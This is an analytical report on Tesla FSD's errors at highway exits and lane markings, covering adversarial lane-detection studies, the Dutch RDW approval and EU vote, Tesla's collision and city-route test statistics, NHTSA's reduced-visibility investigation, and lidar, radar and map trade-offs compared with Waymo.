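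The clips are also too short to test an exit properly. At 108 km/h, a car on the middle path travels only a quarter of the opening at the example exit in one second, so it would still be three seconds from the gore area when the clip ended.

### Driving-oriented scores

Running a simulation for every image would make training very slow, so Sato and Chen proposed a faster measure. It uses the model's detection for the first step, then has the simulated car follow the correct path and records how far the first detection moved it off course. On altered roads, this measure correlated closely with the full simulation (0.93 to 0.97). On normal roads, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.93, so the measure is only a rough substitute for some models.

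Later work has tried to include the consequences of an error. *EPSM* (2025) describes a lane score with three parts: how far ahead the model detects the lane, how far its lines are from the real ones, and how dangerous the error would be there. If the detected lane extends into oncoming traffic, the score accounts for how fast the vehicles would collide.

That is an improvement for country roads, but it may not help much at highway exits, where the danger is usually a barrier or a ditch rather than oncoming traffic. The score also uses the average sideways error, which can hide a mistake far ahead. If a detected line is correct for 100 metres and 1.8 metres off for the next 20, the average error is only 30 centimetres.

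Measuring where the car ends up is useful for FSD because it works for any software, including an end-to-end network that doesn't output lane lines. But the tester would have to know the route, because a car heading for the ramp should not be penalized for leaving the middle of the highway lane.

### Experiments with altered roads

Sato and Chen's altered roads build on security research that began a few years earlier. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that altered markings on a test site had led a Tesla Model S on Autopilot towards the oncoming lane. A later group reverse-engineered a Model S's lane detection and found that it sorted image pixels into line and background.

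Other researchers worked in simulation, altering the road surface in recorded video so that a model would misplace the lane, while leaving the real lane lines in place. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) counted an attack as successful if the car moved 0.735 metres to the side, enough to touch the line from the middle of a 3.6-metre lane. The study also checked how often the simulated car strayed that far from a human driver's path on an unaltered road, since otherwise a bad simulation could look like a successful attack.

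In successful trials of the earlier experiment whose method Sato and Chen adapted, the car took nearly one second on average to leave its lane. Many drivers need longer than that to take over, so they would have reacted too late to prevent it.

The experiments showed that a model can perform well on ordinary images and still fail badly on a road that a human would have no trouble with. LaneATT had the highest F1 of the four models on TuSimple's own images, at 0.88, but also the largest deviation on altered roads.

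But the researchers designed the alterations to cause errors in particular models, which makes them a worst case. The results are little help in estimating how often skid marks, tar seams or old paint would have the same effect by chance. Most of the evidence also comes from simulations with one forward camera and software that processed each image separately. FSD combines images from several cameras over time and uses a different network, so an alteration that causes errors in one of these models may not affect a current Tesla. The owners who reported that FSD swerved around skid marks in 2025 may have seen the same problem occur naturally, but nobody has tested that by driving the same car over the same road with and without the marks.

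## The European approval of FSD and the evidence behind it

In Europe, an authority must approve a driver-assistance system before a company may sell it, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars and the authorities check them afterwards. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve FSD, after more than 18 months of testing. Tesla has published much of its evidence, including test results for highway exits.

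### Regulation 171 and Article 39

The approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which sets rules for "driver control assistance systems", according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). FSD does not meet all of these rules. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, allows exemptions for technology that existing rules did not foresee, if the manufacturer shows that it is equally safe. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country, and other member states may recognise it. EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states. Ford used the same article for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways, according to RDW.

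Tesla argues that a neural network that imitates human driving does not fit rules written for deterministic software. It asked for five exemptions:

| What Tesla wanted FSD to be allowed to do | What this could mean at an exit |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres by itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, if the car can monitor the driver visually | The car can begin to exit while the driver's hands are off the wheel |
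| Do the same on other roads | The same at forks and turn lanes in towns |
| Start a manoeuvre even if the car has found the driver inattentive or is giving a warning | The car can begin to exit while the driver is looking away |
| Corner harder than the regulation permits | A wrong turn could leave the driver less time |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic | The car could approach the exit faster |

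A driver whose hands are off the wheel needs extra time to reach it. RDW requires drivers to keep their hands free to take over immediately, and the car monitors their eyes.

To support the third exemption, Tesla examined 513 million lane changes by FSD in North America. In 13 million of them, the car had given the driver an attention warning in the preceding seven seconds. In 3 million of those, the warning was to look at the road. The 13 million are 2.5 per cent of the total, which Tesla calls rare. The added risk depends on how often those lane changes were wrong, which the study does not cover.

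RDW also warns that the European and American versions of FSD are not directly comparable. Lambert's swerve in Quebec is therefore weak evidence about European cars, and so are Tesla's American crash statistics.

### The vote in Brussels

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. By 2 December 2026, twelve member states had accepted it, most recently Italy, as Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Germany had not, although its transport minister supports approval across the EU, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026).

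EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The twelve countries that have accepted FSD might not all vote for it, and even if they do, three more countries may not be enough to meet the population rule.

The responsible committee has discussed FSD at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, according to San Vicente's *Tesla FSD* (2026). The draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals expire after six months.

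Tesla has already changed the system for Europe. According to Jakobi, drivers could previously let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, but the maximum is now 10 per cent and resets to zero whenever the car starts. Above 130 km/h, drivers must hold the wheel, and attention warnings come earlier. The European Commission wants further changes on safety grounds. The changes known so far concern speed, attention and the product's name, not lane choice or exits.

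ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objects to the procedure itself, saying that a committee meeting behind closed doors could extend one country's approval to the whole continent without any public debate.

### Collision rates in North America

Tesla's largest study compares collisions in North America with FSD on and with a human driving. It covers January to October 2025 and measures the difference with the incidence rate ratio (IRR):

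IRR = (collisions with FSD ÷ miles with FSD) / (collisions without FSD ÷ miles without FSD)

An IRR of 1 means that the rates are equal, and 0.5 means that the rate with FSD is half as high. On highways, Teslas using FSD had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles, or 0.118 per million. Teslas that people drove themselves had 2,430 in 11,409 million miles, or 0.213 per million. The IRR is 0.55, so the rate was 45 per cent lower with FSD.

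A major collision is one in which an airbag or a similar restraint deploys. The comparison cars have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, human driving | IRR (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
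| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

Chance cannot explain these differences, but confounders, which are other differences between the two groups, might. For example, drivers use FSD for a larger share of their highway miles than of their other miles, and highways have fewer collisions per mile. With all roads combined, FSD's collision rate is 61 per cent lower, but it would be only 49 per cent lower if human drivers had driven on the same mix of roads as FSD. Tesla accounts for this by comparing each type of road separately.

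Tesla lists four confounders that it could not control for in its fleet studies:

- traffic density and congestion;
- weather and the condition of the road surface;
- time of day and lighting;
- the difficulty of the situation, such as merging in heavy traffic or driving through roadworks.

An invented example shows how much these could matter. Suppose collisions occur at a rate of 0.1 per million miles in easy conditions and 0.4 in difficult ones, whoever is driving. If 90 per cent of FSD miles but only 60 per cent of human miles are easy, the overall rate is 0.13 for FSD and 0.22 for humans. The IRR is 0.59, even though FSD has no effect on safety in this example. The real difference in conditions may be much smaller, but nobody can tell from the published data. Tesla acknowledges that its results are associations, not estimates of cause and effect.

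Tesla also leaves out crashes if FSD was off for the last five seconds before impact. By Musk's account of the timing, the Houston crash would count by a margin of only one second.

The most useful comparison for exits is between 2024 and 2025, because Tesla moved its highway driving to an end-to-end network around the end of September 2024. The rate of major collisions on highways was 0.101 per million miles in the first ten months of 2024 and 0.118 in the same months of 2025. The 2024 data include only 29 collisions, so the true change could be anything from a 21 per cent fall to a 75 per cent rise. On urban collectors, the rate fell by 43 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The data do not yet show that the new network reduced major collisions on highways, though it may have.

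Tesla also compares FSD in America with manually driven Teslas in Europe. It writes that FSD does better on every type of road, but in its own table the rates of major collisions on highways are practically equal (0.118 with FSD and 0.117 without). European highways are safer than American ones, so FSD might have a lower rate on them, but this would have to be measured in Europe.

None of these figures isolates errors at exits or lane markings. Like the federal crash reports, they leave out errors that a driver corrected in time. The dashboard cites its fourth study as evidence that drivers now disengage FSD less often, but that study covers only driver fatigue.

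### Zero collisions in 793,000 miles

Tesla reports that its engineers also drove FSD for more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision "due to FSD performance". Elsewhere in the same document, Tesla gives the total as 993,940 miles, so the lower figure is probably an older count.

A system can have some risk of collision and still record none over a limited distance. If collisions happen at random at a constant rate, and three are expected over a given distance, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. For zero collisions in 793,000 miles, the upper limit on the collision rate at 95 per cent confidence is therefore three in 793,000 miles, or about one in 264,000. With the larger total, the limit is about one in 332,000 miles.

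European customers who drive their Teslas themselves have far fewer collisions than that. They have about one major or minor collision every 960,000 miles, according to Tesla's data adjusted to the engineers' mix of roads. At that rate, they would have about a 44 per cent chance of driving 793,000 miles without a collision. Tesla would need almost three million collision-free miles to show, with the same confidence, that the collision rate with FSD is no higher than theirs.

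Unlike ordinary drivers, the engineers had training from Tesla. They also drove another 1.95 million miles without FSD and again had no collisions. The result may therefore be due as much to the drivers as to the software.

Tesla supplements the collision counts with indirect measures. On European highways, FSD cornered at 3 m/s² or more 7.4 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 29.5 times for customers driving themselves, which suggests a smoother ride. But the FSD rate is based on 877 events, and one swerve at an exit would have added at most one to that total. The count also includes any cornering above the threshold, whether the road required it or the car took a wrong turn.

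### Over 230,000 tests in six cities

The study most relevant to exits took place in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. Tesla chose one route of about 28 to 57 km in each city, with many junctions, crossings and other difficult places. Its trained drivers completed 611 runs with FSD. Tesla says it had not trained the software on these routes.

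Each encounter with a place or sign on Tesla's list counts as one test. FSD passes if it handles the encounter safely and legally without the driver taking over. It fails if the driver has to disengage it to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. Disengagements elsewhere on the route do not count.

| Type of test | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 73,230 | 572 | 0.8% |
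| Pedestrian crossings | 47,474 | 161 | 0.3% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 2.5% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 1.1% |
| Highway entries | 829 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Highway exits | 861 | 51 | 5.9% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| Keeping out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 95 | 7.1% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 1.0% |

A high pass rate can still mean many failures. Tesla advertises a pass rate of 98.9 per cent for roundabouts, but FSD failed 74 of the 6,974 tests.

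The overall pass rate of 99 per cent similarly works out at 3.7 failures per run, or one every 10 km. There may have been fewer takeovers than failures, because one takeover at a junction with traffic lights could count as two failures. Tesla also designed the routes to be harder than normal driving. Even so, "over 99 per cent" gives a poor idea of how often the driver was needed.

FSD failed at exits about 25 times as often as at entries. All the exit failures in daytime tests came from one city, which Tesla does not name. The driver had to take over in 26 of the 113 exit tests there, or 23 per cent, while FSD passed all 507 in the other five cities. Several other counts for that city are exact multiples of 113, such as 339 speed signs and 452 stop signs, so the tests there probably repeated one route with a single exit.

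In rain, FSD likewise failed in two of 12 tests in what appears to be the same city and in none of 66 tests in the others. By subtraction, it also failed in 25 of the 241 exit tests outside daytime, but it is unclear where.

A failure that keeps happening at one exit is much easier to investigate than a single swerve like Lambert's, but Tesla has not published the cause. The car might be entering the ramp too fast rather than following a wrong path, since either error would require the driver to take over.

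The exit results also cover few places. FSD encountered 1.4 exits per run on average, so the six routes together probably contain fewer than a dozen exits. Tesla's 95 per cent confidence interval for the exit pass rate, 92.3 to 95.5 per cent, was calculated as if the 861 tests were independent. Many were repeats at the same exit, so the interval is much too narrow for European exits in general.

The results include no separate score for lane markings or lane choice. A turn from the wrong lane might count as a failure at a junction, but the results don't report left and right turns separately, although Tesla lists them among the tested scenarios. The closest category is keeping out of bus lanes, which requires the car to detect markings. Most of the bus-lane failures came from one city, where FSD failed in 58 of 291 daytime tests.

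The definition of a pass also allows some route errors. A car that misses its exit but drives on safely and legally would apparently still pass.

Tesla classes none of the 2,267 failures as safety-critical. This is hard to check because a driver took over each time and, as at exit 217, nobody knows what the car would have done otherwise. Tesla argues that it is wrong to judge FSD by its manoeuvres alone, because its safety also depends on the driver and the monitoring system. That is reasonable for estimating how many people get hurt. But the results measure FSD together with a trained driver, and customers may be slower to notice a wrong turn.

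### Reuters and the safety statistics

In 2026, Reuters published two investigations into Tesla's safety claims. For the first, dated 28 May and reprinted by Carrier Management, 11 traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's public statistics, and ten of them called the statistics misleading marketing.

Tesla had claimed that cars using its driver-assistance systems travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average American driver. It counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but the national figure included every crash that required a tow. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the comparison using only airbag crashes on both sides and found a factor of about three.

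Benedetti does not conclude that FSD is three times as safe, because the comparison has other problems. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of most brands have better safety equipment. Drivers also tend to switch assistance off where it feels unsafe. Tesla later left Autopilot out of the figures and reduced its claim to seven times as safe, but it still compared different types of crashes.

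The second investigation, on 15 June, concerned the Dutch approval. In November 2024, Tesla had sent RDW a letter that linked to these statistics, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

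According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW compared test cars using FSD in Europe with recent Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's analysis. RDW also spent more than 3,000 hours on its own testing on tracks and public roads, including over 1,000 test runs. The assessment used data from 1.8 million km driven with FSD in Europe.

This answers the main accusation, because if RDW used European data, the error with airbags and towing did not affect its comparison. Tesla's newer collision study also avoids that error, since it compares Teslas with Teslas and uses the same definition of a collision for both groups. The objection that drivers choose when to use FSD still applies to that study.

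At European customers' collision rate, 1.8 million km of driving would produce only about one collision, too few to compare collision rates usefully. RDW must therefore have relied mainly on indirect measures and its own tests. It has not published results for exits or lane markings, and says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, but that comparison does not show whether it is safer than driving without one. ETSC argues that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that FSD improves road safety when used correctly. It adds that independent research has found no safety benefit from such systems beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. Tesla's tables now provide some public evidence, but outsiders cannot check the records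 behind them.

By June, customers in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million km with FSD in nearly 40,000 Teslas "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. European customers driving themselves would be expected to have about 17 collisions over that distance, including four in which airbags deployed. No collisions at all would be strong evidence in FSD's favour, but RDW does not define a relevant incident and may have excluded crashes that other drivers caused. Tesla has to report to RDW every month instead of once a year, so it should be possible to count collisions and takeovers at exits.

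### What Tesla's video labellers saw

For the first investigation, Reuters also interviewed nine former data labellers and a former engineer. Labellers watch video from customers' cars and label features such as kerbs and road markings so that the software can learn from it. Hundreds of labellers work in Utah.

The former labellers said FSD sometimes failed to brake on freeway off-ramps, and that in one case the car hit a concrete wall. Two people described cars that failed to avoid roadworks. Seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

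Reuters did not see the videos, and the labellers' accounts do not include software versions or the total number of clips. Labellers see only the clips their managers assign, many of which show mistakes. Their accounts are good evidence that such errors happened and that Tesla knew about them, but not that they were common. Failing to brake on a ramp is also a different error from choosing the wrong path, though either can make the car hit a barrier.

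Two labellers said that for weeks before Tesla's robotaxi event at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove prototypes along the planned route every night, and labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating kerbs and road markings in the video. Others described similar work before the launch of the robotaxi service in Austin. One former employee said the cars learned particular manoeuvres on particular streets.

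If that is right, FSD's performance on a prepared route is a poor guide to how it will drive elsewhere. The reliability of the results from the six European cities therefore depends heavily on Tesla's assurance that it did not train FSD on those routes. An independent tester could remove this doubt by choosing new routes and keeping them secret until the day of the test.

### A road test around Brussels

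Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD in July 2026. The test covered about 400 km in three days, including 30 km/h streets around Brussels, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

FSD exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones, at an average of 44 km/h. The screen displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of the zones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. The tests also covered six cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists and the limit is 30 km/h. FSD did not display the correct limit in any of them. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the driver had to stop it several times.

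The screen often showed that the car had recognised a 30 km/h sign, yet the limit it displayed was 50. In those cases, the software may have used an incorrect map entry instead of the sign, or it may have misjudged where the sign applied. Tesla's later restriction on speeding would not fix this, because a 10 per cent margin above a mistaken limit of 50 km/h allows 55 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

The group also found that FSD was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way early. The group recorded video, so its findings are easier to check than a driver's recollection. However, three days in one region cannot establish how often FSD makes these errors across Europe. RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

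Johanna.be tested low-speed traffic rules, not highway exits, but its method would suit exits well. A group with one car and a few cameras could test the same 20 exits several times, on routes that take the exit and routes that stay on the highway, and record each path and takeover.

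## Would lidar, radar or detailed maps have prevented these errors?

Driving past the same exits many times would show how often FSD fails there, but not whether a car with more sensors would fail less often. The best public evidence of what cameras can miss comes from a group of crashes in which lane markings were not the cause.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into four crashes in which FSD was on and visibility was poor. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, involving one death and one injury, and was looking into six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 Teslas.

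On 28 November 2023, a Model Y on FSD hit and killed Johna Story, aged 71, at high speed on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. She had got out to help direct traffic in the glare of the sun after an earlier accident. Tesla has settled with her family for an undisclosed sum, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026).

Any camera can lose its view in low sun, and NHTSA's complaint is that the car didn't detect the problem. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

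Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, and would have made no difference to the other six. There may have been more than nine such crashes, because Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently.

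On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that it had solved glare with "direct photon-counting", a claim that NHTSA reviewed. The term presumably means that the network receives raw brightness values from the image sensor instead of a processed picture, which would keep detail that processing discards. It could not recover parts of the image where the sensor is already at its maximum, or light that fog has scattered before it reaches the lens.

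In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far the car's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. One question concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

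NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September 2026 to answer eight of the questions, including the one about that document, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA has apparently not announced a recall or closed the investigation since. It usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would be finished by September 2027. This stage can include comparisons with other manufacturers' cars, so it may produce better evidence on sensors than is now public.

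The lack of other sensors most plausibly mattered in this group of crashes. Radar works in all three conditions and is good at tracking a moving vehicle ahead, so it might well have helped where FSD lost track of one. A person standing on a highway is a much harder target for radar. Lidar should have detected Story, since glare hardly affects it, but dense fog can stop it from working too.

### Paint, road edges and barriers

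A lane error depends on different information from a crash in fog. The table gives what each source can contribute at an exit.

| | Painted line | Edge of the road | Concrete barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, shape and direction, if the paint stands out | A change in colour or texture, hard to make out in the dark | Visible in decent light, but the software has to infer the distance |
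| Radar | Almost nothing | Guardrails, coarsely | A reflection that resembles those of signs and bridges |
| Lidar | A brighter reflection than asphalt, mostly at short range | A step up to a kerb or down to a ditch | Shape and distance, directly |
| HD map | Position at the last survey | Position at the last survey | Position at the last survey |

Radar has trouble with stationary objects because it measures closing speed, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second closes on a barrier, a road sign and a bridge at nearly the same speed. Closing speed can therefore distinguish a moving car from the background, but it can't tell the barrier from the sign or the bridge. Direction doesn't help much either. At a distance of 100 metres, a simple radar that resolves angles of 3 degrees can only separate objects about 5.2 metres apart, which is wider than a lane. Newer imaging radars have finer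 angular resolution.

Lidar and cameras share a difficulty with flat paint. Seen from a height *h*, a point on a level road at distance *d* lies only slightly below the horizon. A small change in the viewing angle, Δ*θ* in radians, moves that point along the road by about

*d*² Δ*θ* / *h*

Lidar scans the road in rows of laser points, and the gaps between rows widen with distance. With a sensor 1.8 metres up and rows 0.1 degrees apart, the gap is 2.4 metres at a distance of 50 metres and 9.7 metres at 100. An American lane dash is about three metres long, so a single sweep can miss it at 100 metres. Five or six rows would hit a barrier one metre high at the same distance, because it stands upright. Lidar is therefore much better at detecting obstacles than at reading road markings far ahead.

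For a camera, the same formula gives the error in distance. If a bump tips a camera 1.4 metres above the road by 0.05 degrees, a point 100 metres away seems about six metres nearer or farther than it is. The same angular error sideways shifts the point by only nine centimetres. Software can reduce the distance error by using motion and several cameras, but sideways position matters more for following a lane, and cameras measure it well.

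A 2021 experiment is consistent with this. Researchers at Tsinghua University and MIT built HDMapNet, a network that maps the road around a car, and tested it with cameras, with lidar and with both. They scored it by how much its lines overlapped with the real ones. For the lines between lanes, cameras scored 41 per cent and lidar 27. For the edges of the road, lidar scored 45 per cent and cameras 40. The combination scored 46 per cent on lane lines and 56 on edges.

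Lidar helped a little in detecting paint and a lot in detecting edges. The scores come from city streets and a fairly coarse lidar, and both kinds of sensor have since improved, so the numbers themselves should not be applied to highway exits.

Lidar can also be distorted near highly reflective signs, which could matter at highway exits because they have some of the largest reflective signs on the road. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it redesigned its lidar partly to avoid this distortion.

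### Mountain View with other sensors

Nobody has rerun any of this report's cases with different sensors, so the answers here are inferences from the records and from how the sensors work.

Lidar might not have prevented the steering error at Mountain View. Worn paint has lost much of the material that reflects both laser and visible light, and the lines around the gore area were in better condition. Software that looked for the clearest pair of lines could have made the same choice with lidar as it did with a camera.

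Lidar of reasonable quality would, however, have detected the barrier as an upright object in the middle of the supposed lane. When the car settled between the gore lines under Autopilot, it was still about 103 metres from the attenuator, and full braking would have stopped it in roughly half that distance. If the software had been allowed to brake for the barrier, Huang would very probably have survived.

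The car's radar probably detected the barrier too, but the software did not brake for it. Lidar would have made the barrier much easier to distinguish from a bridge. That would have justified letting lidar detections trigger braking more readily, but a carmaker would still have had to write software that used them.

An HD map could have helped the car detect the error earlier. Assuming a lane 3.6 metres wide, the car's centre was at least 1.8 metres from the middle of its lane by the time it crossed the worn line. A car that knows its position to within 20 centimetres can use the map to recognise that it is leaving its lane. Ordinary satellite positioning isn't accurate enough for this, because its error may be larger than that distance.

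### Exit 217 and the turn lanes

At exit 217 in Quebec, the road was clear of obstacles and the paint was fresh. Lidar could have detected that the ground dropped away beyond the shoulder, even in the dark, but not why there was no ramp. The detection would have left little time to react, since a car leaving the road at 5 degrees is off the pavement within two seconds.

A check against the map and the route would have addressed the error more directly, and it doesn't need an HD map. The opening of an exit is often more than 100 metres long, and ordinary positioning is accurate enough to tell whether the car is before or after it. A rule would forbid the car to start an exit once the map shows that it has passed the ramp.

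But a bad map entry is one of the more likely explanations for the swerve, and a rule that relied on the same map would have allowed it. A safer rule would let the car leave the highway only if the map and the cameras both showed a ramp. The car would then exit where there was no ramp only if the map was wrong and the software also misread the images. If the rule blocked a real exit, for example because of new roadworks, the car would usually just have to take the next one.

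The turn-lane errors in NHTSA's other FSD investigation depend mostly on symbols and rules. The software has to read the arrow on the pavement and connect it to the route. Lidar may detect the arrow's shape at close range, but a camera does so earlier, and only a camera can tell the colour of a traffic light. A map that lists the permitted directions for each lane would help, as long as the markings haven't changed since it was made.

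| Case | Lidar | Radar | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in glare, fog and dust | Probably useful in glare, less so in fog | Probably useful for vehicles ahead | Little use for vehicles and people |
| Mountain View | Probably useful for the barrier, doubtful for the lane | Present, without effect | Probably useful, with precise positioning |
| Exit 217 | Perhaps useful at the last moment | Little use | Probably useful, unless the map caused the error |
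| Turn-lane errors | Little use | No use | Probably useful, if current |

The table omits the fatal road departures at Vineland, Pattonsburg and Vinemont because too little is known about them to say whether lidar would have prevented the deaths.

### Tesla's argument for cameras alone

Elon Musk has called lidar "a fool's errand" and has often pointed out that people drive with two eyes. In August 2025 he also argued on X, in a post quoted by Teslarati, that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." He asked which one wins if they disagree with the cameras, and wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to make the cars safer.

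Some disagreements between sensors are easy to resolve. Suppose a camera estimates that a barrier is 94 metres away, with a typical error of 6 metres, and lidar measures 100 metres, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The standard method averages the two, weighting each value by one over the square of its typical error. The result is 99.998 metres, almost exactly the lidar measurement.

Musk's question is a good one when the sensors disagree about whether anything is there at all. Say that each of two sensors misses 1 per cent of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1 per cent of clear scenes, and that their errors are unrelated:

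| When the car brakes | Missed obstacles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 1.99% | 0.01% |

The designer has to choose which error to accept. A second sensor, particularly an imprecise one such as an older radar, can make the car brake hard on a highway for an obstacle that doesn't exist, which can cause a crash. A better design adjusts to the conditions and gives radar more weight when the sun shines into the camera.

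Tesla faces the same choice with cameras only, because the software that detects poor visibility can also be too sensitive or not sensitive enough. NHTSA has asked what Tesla gave up when it reduced false slowdowns. Removing one of two sensors prevents disagreements between them, but those disagreements also show that one sensor is wrong. According to Electrek, Tesla's engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, but he overruled them.

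Musk added that contention is "why Waymos can't drive on highways", but Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, Waymo suspended freeway driving in May 2026 while it worked on its software. It has since resumed freeway driving.

The argument that cameras are enough because people drive by sight is stronger for lane markings than for almost anything else on the road. Engineers designed paint, arrows and exit signs for people to see, and people find their exits without lidar. The argument is weaker for glare and fog, where human drivers also crash. It also shows only that images contain enough information for a good enough driver, and FSD's errors at well-lit exits suggest that the software does not yet extract all of it.

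Cost is the remaining argument against adding lidar and radar, and it is weakening. Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, 42 per cent fewer sensors than its predecessor, according to Electrek. Waymo attributes part of the cost saving to the spread of affordable lidar in ordinary cars. Electrek has heard that the whole vehicle will soon cost about $60,000, and puts Tesla's cost advantage at roughly $20,000 per car. A robotaxi company can earn that back over years of paid trips, but a private buyer would notice the difference.

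### Waymo's argument for several sensors

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for large-scale self-driving, and that lidar and radar make up for their limitations. The HD map is another input, which Waymo compares to a memory. It is most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and it lets the computer focus on what has changed.

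In a talk reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against relying on cameras alone. He said Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other", because the software merges their data into a single view. He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was almost blank while lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. He argued that a system with weaker sensors improves quickly at first but stops improving before it is safe enough to drive alone.

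Dolgov conceded that cameras are "a very reasonable way to go" for a product that assists a driver, as FSD (Supervised) does. His argument therefore applies less to Lambert's car in Quebec than to the driverless cars Tesla plans and the robotaxis it already runs with cameras alone. It still applies to supervised driving to the extent that drivers stop paying attention.

By Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Waymo differs from Tesla in its maps, software, choice of streets and remote staff as well as its use of lidar, so the figure cannot show how much of the reduction is due to lidar.

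One of those other differences, a separate checking system, may matter more at exits. Waymo's system checks each path its main software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Such a check could have blocked the turn at exit 217, and it would not require lidar. A Waymo executive told the news site Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo competes with Tesla in selling rides, so it has a commercial interest in how end-to-end networks are judged.

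### Lane errors by cars with lidar

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed parts of freeways, even though they have lidar, radar and HD maps. This suggests that missing sensors are not the main cause of lane errors.

One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and into roadworks. One passenger said the car became confused near a merge, where "the lanes were kind of all merging", according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the 13 events.

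Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles with its older system of 29 cameras and five lidars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

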